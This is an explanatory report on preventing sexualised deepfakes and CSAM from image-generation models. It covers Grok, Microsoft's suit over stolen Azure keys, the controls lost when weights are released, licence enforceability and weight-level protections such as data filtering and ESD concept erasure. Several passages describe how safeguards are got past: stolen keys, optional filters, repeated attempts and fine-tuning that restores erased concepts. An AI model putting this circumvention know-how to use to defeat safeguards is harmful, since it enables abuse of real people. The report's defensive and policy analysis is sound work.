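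The estimate for children rests on only 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and a person's age is often hard to judge from a picture. The larger estimate of 3 million images is statistically much more precise, but the Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, so not all of those images were NCII.

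Elon Musk, who owns X, had sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so the two were not on good terms. But the New York Times also found a very large number, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

xAI did not have the problem of rare events. If 65% of a service's images are sexualised, a classifier with the error rates in the earlier example would almost never raise a false alarm about them. Nor did the company need to search private logs to discover what was happening, because Grok posted the images publicly on X.

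On January 9, X restricted the feature to paying users. That meant fewer people could use it and tied them to a payment, but it did not forbid the images. The Independent reports that technical limits on edits that undress people followed on January 14, 16 days after the launch. The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed such edits. The company could evidently change what its users could do, and it could have applied the same limits before launch.

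Governments reacted within weeks. According to SpaceDaily, several countries banned Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it first, both temporarily. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X in January. The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft tried to enforce its rules against people who had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI Service. The service gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, including DALL-E. Each customer has an API key, a secret code that identifies its account. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using customers' keys to make illicit images. It investigated and found that thieves had collected the keys from public websites, as ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports.

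The theft undermined the account check because the requests appeared to come from paying businesses. According to Microsoft, six people built tools for breaking into its service and other companies' services, and another ten used the tools to get around the safeguards. The company says the group made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit.

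Microsoft revoked the network's access and strengthened its safeguards. In December 2024 it also sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, in a case that was sealed from the public until mid-January. Microsoft later named several developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

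A lawsuit against unknown people can still be useful. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the first filing also helped the company learn how the network operated. Some members created the tools. Others adapted and supplied them to customers, often with different levels of service and payment, and the customers made the images.

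Microsoft does not appear to have announced a final judgment against the people it named. Even if it wins one, collecting damages from a defendant in Iran would be very difficult. In practice, the network has so far lost its access and website, and four alleged developers have been publicly identified. Microsoft sued about five months after discovering the misuse, whereas it could disable a stolen key as soon as it identified it.

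## Which controls are lost when the weights are released?

When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses every control that depends on seeing or refusing requests. The safety filters become optional, and whatever the developer trained into the weights stays until someone changes it.

| Control on a hosted model | After release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account, identity and payment checks | Gone | A download page can ask for a name, but anyone who has the file can copy it for someone else |
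| Limits on the number of images | Gone | Only the speed of the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Logs and human review | Gone | The requests never reach the developer |
| Warnings, suspensions and bans | Gone | The developer has no account to close |
| Reports to the authorities | Gone for private use | The developer can report only what it finds in public |
| Withdrawal of the model | Gone | Taking down the official download does not delete the copies |
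| Check on the prompt | Optional | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to run the check |
| Matching of uploads against known abuse images | Optional | The same |
| Check on the finished image | Optional | The same |
| Record of an image's origin | Optional | The same |
| Corrections | Optional | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Refusals and gaps trained into the model | Still present, but open to change | They are part of the weights, which further training alters |

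These losses all occur because the person the rules should restrain now runs the software. A hosted service runs the filter on its own machine, so it can withhold a picture before the user receives it. On a home computer, the user already has the picture when the filter examines it.

The optional controls can still be very useful if whoever runs the model wants them. A company that builds a greeting-card app on a released model can check its customers' prompts, keep logs and close accounts, just as a host would. The filters that some developers supply with their weights help such a company, but they don't stop someone who downloads the model to make the images they block.

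*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that adversarial prompts can draw harmful output from hosted models as well as released ones. A key defense is to add safeguards outside the model that monitor for misuse and intervene, but only a host can require them. The paper also reports that modified released models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. That fits the table, although offenders may also prefer these models because they are free.

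Legitimate users also benefit from this change. A hospital, or a fashion house with an unannounced collection, can work on pictures it would not send to another company's servers, and nobody keeps a record of its prompts.

### Five tries or five hundred

Limits and bans matter because no safeguard works every time. If a forbidden request succeeds with probability p, then k independent requests all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

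| Chance that one request succeeds | 5 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |

If a host bans people after five attempts, a user facing a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of getting a forbidden image. Nobody counts the attempts of a person who runs the model at home. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX 3 Image Klein makes a one-megapixel picture in under 9 seconds on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a hundred attempts take about 15 minutes and five hundred take an hour and a quarter. (The 1% is only an illustration, since the company has not announced a violation rate for this model.)

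Better protection in the model mostly just slows down someone running the released weights on their own graphics card. If the protection fails 1% of the time, they need 69 tries for an even chance of success, which takes about ten minutes on that card. At 0.1%, they need 693 tries, or about an hour and three-quarters. On the hosted service, which allows only five tries, the same improvement would make a user about ten times less likely to succeed.

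The host's advantage depends on keeping banned users from returning. Someone who opens twenty accounts and makes five attempts with each has made a hundred attempts, which brings the chance of success back to 63%. It therefore matters whether opening a new account requires a new payment card or only a new email address.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely exactly true. Suppose half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but a person who picks one request and repeats it a hundred times has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 63%. In the extreme case, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so repeating a request does not help.

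People who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every try, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 14%. A published violation rate averages many requests, so readers cannot tell from it which of these cases applies. A developer would have to report separately how often persistent testers succeed. If a user trains the model further, p changes and the original rate no longer applies.

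### Flaws that come to light later

A host that finds a weakness can fix it for all later requests. The developer of a released model can only publish a corrected version and take down the old one. Careful app operators will probably switch, but people who exploit the flaw have good reason to keep their old copy.

Taking down the old version still has some effect, because new users then have to find a copy elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

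The developer may also learn of a flaw late or not at all, because a released model runs on many machines and its use is hard for anyone to track. This is partly why Kamachee and colleagues had to estimate use from search results.

Techniques for changing models also keep improving after release. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a particular person's likeness, was published a month after Stable Diffusion was released. Stability AI could not have tested the model against it before the release, and could not take the weights back once it appeared.

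### Stable Diffusion 1.x, August 2022

Stability AI released its model in very short stages. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (August 18, 2022) reports that just over a thousand researchers had received the code the week before and that the company expected a public release within weeks. The article also notes that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

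ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reported that the model leaked before its public release and that people on the forum 4chan and elsewhere used it to make nude images. Stability AI still released the weights to everyone later that month.

The release came with a licence, a user agreement and a safety filter, and it followed a period of beta testing. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that none of this was a substantial barrier to misuse:

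- **The licence and user agreement** set rules for people whose requests Stability AI could not see. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable for a released model.
- **The beta testing** did not, as far as anyone has reported, include attempts to make NCII.
- **The filter** was separate software that a user could leave out.

The training data made these weaknesses much more serious. Stability AI trained the model on pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to images on the web. LAION, the organisation that compiled it, had warned that the collection was uncurated and might contain harmful material. It contained a substantial amount of sexual content, as well as CSAM. The filter was the main barrier between users and what the model had learned from those pictures, so a user who left it out gained much more than they would have if the model had learned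 little about nudity.

Within months, communities had formed to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Their members fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sexual material and built interfaces that needed no technical skill. By September 2023, 34 services offering synthetic NCII were drawing more than 24 million visitors a month, according to a count by the research firm Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Not all of that traffic can be attributed to Stable Diffusion, because tools for undressing people in photographs had been spreading since 2017 and the count does not show which model each service used.

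Some users protested when Stability AI removed nude images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* describes. Emad Mostaque, who then led the company, replied that people could fine-tune the new model on such images. He also said that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children.

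In his first answer, he concedes that a user willing to do some training could put the material back. His second is a strong argument for filtering the data. Neither answer affects version 1.x, which anyone who disliked the change could keep using.

### Between hosting and release

A developer can choose intermediate forms of access, between keeping the weights to itself and giving them to everyone. These keep some of the controls in the table and give up others.

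**Hosted fine-tuning** keeps most of the controls. The customer uploads training pictures, the host trains the model, and the result stays on the host's servers. Black Forest Labs launched such a service for its FLUX Pro model in January 2025. The host can compare the training pictures with lists of known abuse images, test the adapted model and delete it if necessary. But the training may weaken the model's refusals, so the host has to rely more on its filters. The pictures may also look harmless, since twenty ordinary photographs of one woman look the same whether she or a former partner uploaded them.

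**Sharing weights with selected partners** gives up more control. The developer knows who has a copy and can write filters, inspections and penalties into the contract, but it can't see the requests. If it ends the contract, it has to trust the partner to delete the file. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the launch plan for FLUX 3, which includes "private weight access" to the image and video models. Black Forest Labs also offers its engineers to companies that license and fine-tune FLUX weights, which probably gives it some idea of what those companies are building.

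If a partner leaks the file, the effect is the same as a release, except that the developer did not choose the date. The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, ten partners give a 1% chance of a leak and a thousand give 63%. The 0.1% is invented, but Stable Diffusion's first stage involved about a thousand people, and the model leaked.

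**A third-party host** that runs released weights, as NVIDIA does with FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, can restore nearly every control in the table for its own users. Hosts vary in how thoroughly they moderate, and a user banned by one can go to another.

**Hosting first and releasing later** lets a developer keep every control until release. This order makes sense because the developer can release a hosted model at any time but cannot take back released weights. While the model is hosted, the developer sees what people ask for, finds weaknesses its testers missed and can fix them in every copy. To learn how the released version will behave, however, it has to record the model's outputs before the filters act. It also has to do its own fine-tuning, because customers without the weights can't show what further training can do.

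### FLUX 3, from July to October 2026

Black Forest Labs followed roughly this order with its newest family of models. When it opened early access to the video model on July 23, it promised in *FLUX 3* (2026) that each capability would become widely available only after an early-access phase. One stated purpose of that phase was "rigorous safety-testing".

Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein twelve weeks later, on October 15, and reported several checks in the meantime. Black Forest Labs (2026) describes its image training data, more than a billion pictures, as "safety-filtered" in a summary that follows a European Commission template. The video model became generally available through the company's API on August 4. According to the announcement in Releasebot's collection, Cinder, the outside firm that had tested FLUX.2, evaluated the video model before that release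 for several risks, including non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

Black Forest Labs says that it filtered Klein's training data, fine-tuned the model to suppress harmful behaviour, and had its own staff and Cinder try to get forbidden images from it. It reports "substantially fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open weights models", but the announcement gives no number of tests and no violation rate, absolute or relative. The company published more about FLUX.2, reporting nearly 4,000 test prompts and a tenfold advantage over other models.

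Black Forest Labs may have followed the same order as it did earlier with *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*. According to that model's card, the developers did more safety training in response to what outside testers found, then commissioned a final evaluation before the release. This order is sensible because any repair has to come before the first download.

Klein became available through the API and as a download on the same day, so the twelve weeks of earlier hosting were for larger models in the same family. A smaller model may fail on different requests, so the company may have learned less about Klein in those weeks than the dates suggest. The announcement does not mention any lessons from the hosted use.

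Its safety paragraph also does not mention testing Klein after further training, although the company built the base version for fine-tuning and two outside toolkits supported this from the first day. The reported checks therefore cover prompts and uploaded pictures, which a host could also have restricted, but not further training, which anyone with suitable hardware has been able to do since October 15.

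Black Forest Labs also plans to release the weights of FLUX 3 Dev, a model that will generate video and audio as well as images. Before the release, the company can still fine-tune the model on lawful stand-in material to see which protections fail, then repair them.

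## Can a licence that forbids misuse be enforced?

A licence that forbids harmful uses only works if users comply with it or a court makes them. A developer has a good claim against a company that has agreed to the licence and pays for it, but a doubtful one against a stranger who obtained a copy of the model. The developer will also rarely know who the stranger is.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a ban on harmful use, despite clear evidence that people were breaking such bans. Microsoft has sued over stolen keys, but that case concerned a hosted service. Henderson and Lemley think developers probably have good reason to hold back, because they might lose.

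### How the licence is meant to work

A behavioural-use licence permits people to use a model on certain conditions and lists the uses that the developer forbids. Many belong to a family known as Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, an idea that dates from 2018. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, has the usual parts:

- **Permission.** People may run, change and share the model free of charge for non-commercial purposes.
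- **Forbidden uses.** These include surveillance, military use and generating "unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, or non-consensual intimate images".
- **Passing the terms on.** Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, must include the licence. Each new recipient then gets permission directly from Black Forest Labs.
- **Termination.** The permission ends automatically when a user breaks any of the terms, and the user must stop using the model.

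Unlike many other licences, the FLUX licence requires users either to "implement and maintain content filtering measures" against unlawful content or to review the model's pictures before distributing or displaying them.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) write in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* that if someone breaks such a licence, the developer can ask a court for damages or an injunction (an order to stop). Several of these researchers belong to the group that promotes these licences.

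Older licences are less specific than the FLUX licence, which forbids generating non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) at all. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, from November 2022, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Henderson and Lemley read terms like this as covering NCII, but a user could argue that a picture nobody else has seen does not harass anyone.

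Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [klein] 4B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with that model may be a crime, but it does not breach the licence.

### How many models have one

In January 2024, about 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence, and another 3,566 had Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also lists forbidden uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, later examined 1.7 million models on the site. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% had an open-source licence such as Apache 2.0.

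That works out at about 79,000 models with behavioural-use licences. The number had grown by about three-quarters, but the share had fallen from more than 20%. The two counts may have classified some licences differently. More than a million models had no licence. Some of those may be modified versions of models whose licences required people to pass the terms on, but the counts don't show how many.

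McDuff and colleagues also run a website that helps developers build a licence from 25 standard clauses, ten of them compulsory. People had used it to make 308 licences by May 2025. One compulsory clause forbids imitating or altering a real person's appearance without informed consent, which would cover NCII and much else. None of the 25 clauses mentions sexual images or child abuse.

### Does anyone own the weights?

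Owners normally enforce a software licence through copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes the owner's copyright, and the licence grants that permission. If a user breaks a condition of the licence, the permission no longer covers the copying, and the owner can sue for infringement without showing that the user agreed to the licence's terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that owners of open-source software can enforce licence conditions this way.

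Henderson and Lemley argue that a licence that forbids misuse probably can't be enforced for model weights, because nobody holds a copyright in them. US copyright protects works created by humans. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but the training program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares someone who writes a prompt to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and generally doesn't treat the prompt writer as the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to a developer and its weights.

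Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation. An image model's weights are instructions for a calculation that turns noise and a prompt into a picture, so a court could well treat them as a process or method of operation.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a file of numbers that people can't read. They argue that a compiled program is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, while no person wrote the weights in any form.

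A developer could try to rely on a copyright in something other than the weights. It probably owns the code that runs the model, but users can switch to other code that does the same job. It might claim copyright in the training collection as a creative selection, although developers gather most of their data automatically from the web. To extend that claim to the weights, it would have to argue that the weights contain the collection. Copyright owners suing AI companies make the same argument, and the companies deny it.

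Even a valid copyright might not be enough to enforce a ban on misuse. US courts treat some licence terms as conditions of the permission and others as ordinary promises, and only a breach of a condition can lead to a copyright claim. The condition must also be closely tied to a right such as copying, so a ban on harassing people may not qualify.

The FLUX licence requires anyone who shares the model to display a notice that includes the words "Copyright Black Forest Labs Inc." Displaying the notice doesn't create a copyright. If the model has no copyright protection, a person who has the file needs no permission to run it, and the developer has to rely on contract law to enforce the licence.

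### Who has agreed to the terms?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Developers often get that agreement through their official download pages. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* page, FLUX.2 [dev] is a gated model on Hugging Face, which means people can access it only after meeting the developer's conditions. US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that merely appear on a website.

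The FLUX licence states that anyone who downloads or uses the model agrees to its terms. This term is hard to apply to someone who has never seen the licence. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and they found a web page that ran Stable Diffusion without displaying any terms.

Suppose Anna accepts the FLUX licence, downloads the model and uploads a copy without the licence. Ben downloads that copy and makes sexual images of a colleague. If Black Forest Labs held a copyright in the weights, it could sue Ben for copying them. If it has only a contract with Anna, it can sue her for failing to pass on the terms, but it has no contract with Ben.

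Black Forest Labs would then have to show what Anna's breach had cost it. The colleague has suffered serious harm, but the company may have no loss that it can measure in money. It could ask for an injunction against Anna, but that would not remove Ben's copy. The colleague can't sue under the licence, because it expressly gives no rights to third parties.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

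Anna might also argue that copyright law overrides her agreement. In the United States, state law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. This rule, called preemption, can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to control something Congress had left free for everyone.

US courts disagree about how far preemption reaches into contracts. Henderson and Lemley discuss three decisions in particular:

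| Case | What happened | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | A buyer broke the terms that came with a database | The contract stood, because it bound only the two parties and so was not equivalent to copyright |
| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | The song-lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions against its terms of use | Copyright law overrode the claim, which was really about copying |
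| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | X tried to use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts | Copyright law overrode the claims, because X would "entrench its own private copyright system" |

Many US courts follow the 1996 decision, which would help a developer. But the two later decisions are closer to the situation of a developer trying to control copies of weights it may not own.

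Henderson and Lemley still expect bans on harmful uses to be more enforceable than terms that stop people from competing with the developer. A contract claim can survive preemption by copyright law if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A ban on sexual images of real people protects privacy, which has little to do with copying. The judge in the X case also said copyright law should not interfere with state privacy laws.

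By the same reasoning, the duty to pass on the licence terms looks less enforceable than the ban on NCII, because the duty directly regulates copying and sharing. A court could therefore uphold the ban but refuse to enforce the clause requiring users to pass it on.

### Laws against hacking and circumvention

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who have lawful access to a computer don't break this law merely by misusing what they find there. Henderson and Lemley apply this to a user who removes the safety filter from a released model and uses the model to make non-consensual intimate images. They think the developer would have no claim under the Act, because the user already had lawful access to the whole model.

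The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, so a developer could rely on it only if the lock protected a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office also considers that getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under this law.

### A European analysis

The doubts extend beyond US law. *Licences for local AI models* (2025), by the Austrian law firm Schönherr, starts from the rule that copyright protects software only if a programmer had some creative freedom in writing it. Technical requirements largely determine how a developer arranges a model's layers, and training determines the weights. The firm therefore concludes that copyright may not always support a model's licence.

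The developer would then have to prove that it had a contract with the user. The firm notes that under Austrian law, a user has little reason to admit to an agreement that restricts them. The contract would also hardly affect people who got the model through unofficial channels, as many did when Meta's first Llama model leaked.

These are predictions about what courts would do. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may hold against a user who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow the 1996 decision. But they advise policymakers not to count on licences until a court has ruled on one. (California already relies on them, in a law that makes developers revoke licences in some cases.)

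### Finding out who broke the licence

Even a developer with a perfect legal claim must first learn that someone has broken the licence, usually from a picture that has turned up in public. It then has to show that its own model made the picture, find out who ran the model, and prove that this person had agreed to the terms. If the picture never leaves a home computer, the developer can't discover the breach.

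McDuff and colleagues, who favour behavioural-use licences, call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Companies that monitor open-source software scan code automatically, review it by hand, or rely on complaints from the public. Scanning can show that a company uses a particular model but not whether that use breaks the licence, because an app for trying on clothes and an app for undressing people might contain the same files.

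McDuff and colleagues suggest a public place to report violations, as well as hidden marks that link a model or its output to the developer. A mark in a picture might show which model made it, but the developer would still have to find out who used the model and whether that person had broken the terms.

Their study counts how many models have these licences, not how many users comply with them, so a rise in adoption is little evidence that the licences prevent misuse. They also mention that developers who lack ways to trace violations may instead weaken a model's abilities in certain areas.

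A licence is much easier to enforce against a company than against a person at home, because a company has a name, an address and usually a public product that the developer can test. The operators of nudification sites are somewhere in between, since they advertise to the public but may hide who they are. The San Francisco City Attorney's 2024 suit against some of them relied on state law rather than on the licences of the models they had used.

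Cost doesn't fully explain why developers haven't sued. Henderson and Lemley point out that some of them are among the largest companies in the world, and that lawyers might take a case about serious abuse without charge. Developers also have reason to be cautious because many collected their training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and a ruling that enforced online terms of use could help those websites sue them.

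### What a licence can do without a lawsuit

McDuff and colleagues argue that licence terms discourage misuse even when nobody enforces them aggressively, because companies have legal departments that check what they have agreed to. *Unlocking the Weights*, written by the law firm Cooley for companies considering released models, calls the licence the "threshold issue" and recommends checking it before deployment. It also advises companies to check the licensing history of modified weights they get from someone else.

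That shows what lawyers tell companies, but not whether companies follow the advice. But Henderson and Lemley also accept that a business may follow a licence to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their own terms.

The ban on NCII may change little for a company with a legal department, which probably would never have sold fake nudes anyway. The requirement to filter could matter more. A small photo-editing company might otherwise leave out the filters to save money, and some of its customers would then use the app to make fake nudes. If its lawyer reads the FLUX licence and insists on a filter, the licence has prevented some abuse without a court case.

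Licences can also support requests to take down copies or modified versions of a model. In 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to unofficial sites hosting its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. A recipient can question whether the developer has any copyright in the weights, which the developer may not want a court to decide. A site may still remove a file under its own rules, and the developer can cite a clear ban in the licence when asking it to do so.

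A developer may find it simpler to sue a commercial user for breaking a ban on commercial use than for misuse. The FLUX licence forbids commercial use, so a site that charges for fake nudes breaks it simply by charging. The developer could then claim the unpaid fee for a commercial licence as a measurable loss. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are less likely to let copyright law override a promise to pay, and that they may treat a ban on commercial use similarly. The developer would still have to show that the site's operator had agreed to the licence.

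The terms can also discourage useful research. The FLUX licence forbids users to "circumvent or remove any usage restrictions". A researcher who fine-tunes the model to see how easily its protections fail may be breaking that rule, even if they plan to report the result to Black Forest Labs. Henderson and Lemley raise the same concern about a similar clause for Llama 3.2, which makes no exception for good-faith research. Such clauses are unlikely to deter someone who wants to make abusive images.

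### Black Forest Labs' "enforceable licenses"

Black Forest Labs wrote in February 2026 that it releases its most capable open-weight models with "enforceable licenses" that prohibit unlawful use and require filters. The claim that these licences are enforceable is best supported for paying businesses.

Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, from August 2026, apply to companies in the European Union that run FLUX [dev] models themselves. Customers must filter their content or review the output, and Black Forest Labs may require them to use reasonable filters that it supplies or endorses. They must also report data such as the number of images they make, or install software that reports it. When the licence ends, they must delete the model and any modified versions.

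These terms avoid most of the problems above because Black Forest Labs knows who the customer is, the customer has agreed to the terms, and unpaid fees are easy to calculate. But a count of images doesn't show what is in them, so a customer that made a thousand fake nudes could report the same number as one that made a thousand product photographs.

Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* also require a business that builds FLUX services into an app to bind its users to "an enforceable end user agreement" and to immediately cut off anyone who breaks it. Black Forest Labs thus relies on the app's operator to close accounts that it can't close itself.

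The company's position is weaker against people who don't pay:

| Who has the model | Have they agreed to the terms? | Can Black Forest Labs find them? | What it could do under the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business with a commercial licence | Yes | Yes | End the licence, demand deletion and sue |
| A hobbyist who accepted the terms on the official page | Probably | Perhaps, through the account | Demand that they stop, or sue if it learns of the breach |
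| A person who got a copy without the licence | Probably not | Rarely | Ask the site that supplied the copy to remove it |
| Anyone using FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Its Apache 2.0 licence forbids no uses | Not relevant | Nothing about how they use the model |

The commercial licences can fairly be called enforceable. The free licence has not been tested against a user who clicked to accept it, and it probably can't be enforced on copies of the model that have lost their terms. The FLUX licence also lets users choose human review instead of filters, and nobody checks whether a person at home does either.

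Black Forest Labs now also sells commercial licences for running FLUX 3 Image Klein, according to its website. These licences give the company a contract with the businesses that buy them, but not with others who have the weights.

Black Forest Labs expects its FLUX.2 [klein] models to be the most widely run on people's own machines. Under the licence for the 4B versions, it has given up even the right to object to misuse.

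## Can a protection be built into the weights?

A protection in the weights is part of the model file, so it still applies when someone switches off the filter and never sees the licence. A developer can leave the forbidden material out of the training data, train the finished model to depict it badly, or try to make it hard to teach the model that material later. These methods can all make abuse harder, but none reliably stops someone willing to train the model further.

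### Filtering the training data

A model learns to depict what its training pictures show. To keep sexual content out, a developer usually runs a classifier over the collection and drops every picture that scores above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more explicit pictures, but it also removes beach photographs, classical paintings and medical pictures.

Filtering the training data leaves no separate program for a downloader to switch off. Fine-tuning can restore the missing content, but somebody has to do that work first. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects an image model's resistance to fine-tuning.

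Stable Diffusion allows a comparison because Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 but not for version 1. SDXL followed in July 2023. Its technical report gives no details about sexual content in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used the model that Stability AI had started including some again. They searched Civitai for sexual pictures and fine-tuned models linked to each version. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

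| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits for sexual pictures, over three search words | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Fine-tuned models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary models | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

Relative to its popularity, people adapted version 2 for sexual content about two and a half times less often than version 1. The raw gap is far larger, largely because people hardly used version 2 for anything. Version 1 has about 200 times as many sexual models as version 2, and about 80 times as many ordinary ones. Searches for sexual pictures on Civitai return at least 1,400 times as many hits for version 1, though the site shows no more than 100,000 results per search and a picture that matches several words counts more than once.

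The adjusted figure may understate the filter's effect, because the filter itself could have made version 2 unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which a filter for adult content doesn't explain. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder. Kamachee and colleagues name design changes and the community's preferences as other possible causes. Like their counts for video, the hits cover sexual content in general, not just NCII.

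### Filtering out pictures of children

Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough to prevent a model from generating it. A model that has learned about children from some pictures and about adult sexual content from others may be able to combine the two. Child-safety organisations including Thorn therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any collection that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the recommendations.

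To test whether filtering works, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94%. If 5% of a collection of two billion pictures showed children, that method would miss six million of them.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Since they could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the pictures. Filtering made the stand-in harder to get, but a user still had a high probability of getting it within 12 prompts. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered model needed about as many prompts as the unfiltered one. Further training could restore the concept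 even when the filter had missed nothing.

Filtering also affected innocent requests. The filtered models were worse at generating playgrounds, and at generating young women when prompted for a woman or a mother. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give hosted models limited protection and released models none.

They did not test filtering out adult sexual content, so their result doesn't settle whether developers should do it. They chose to remove images of children because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define and therefore harder to detect. But a developer worried about both CSAM and NCII can address both by removing sexual content, whereas removing images of children does nothing to protect adults. An earlier research model, trained without any pictures of people, could not be prompted to produce them. That approach would prevent both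 kinds of abuse, but few people would want a generator that can't depict people.

### Concept suppression

Concept suppression modifies a finished model, so it costs far less than training a new one. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a well-known method that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model's own predictions for a concept to steer its output away from it.

The denoiser's noise estimate depends on the prompt, and the difference between its estimates with and without the prompt shows where the prompt is pushing the picture. ESD reverses that push. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy towards this target:

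target = E(x, t) − η × [E(x, c, t) − E(x, t)]

- **x** is the noisy grid.
- **t** is the step, which determines how much noise the grid contains.
- **c** is the encoded text that names the concept.
- **E(x, c, t)** is the frozen model's noise estimate when it receives that text.
- **E(x, t)** is its estimate without any text.
- **η** (eta) is a positive number that sets the strength of the reversal.

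Training adjusts the model F to reduce the average of ‖F(x, c, t) − target‖², the squared distance between its estimate and the target. Suppose that for one number in the grid, the frozen model estimates 0.30 without text and 0.50 with it, so the text raises the estimate by 0.20. With η = 1, the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so F learns to lower the estimate by 0.20 when given the same text. After enough training, a prompt that names the concept steers the image away from it.

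The method needs the words for a concept but no collection of pictures. Its weakness is that what the model learned about the concept may still be in the weights, where later training can bring it back. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, used ESD to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the model on 20 pictures in that style. The style was back within 100 training steps. (In one step, the model processes a small batch of pictures and its weights change slightly.)

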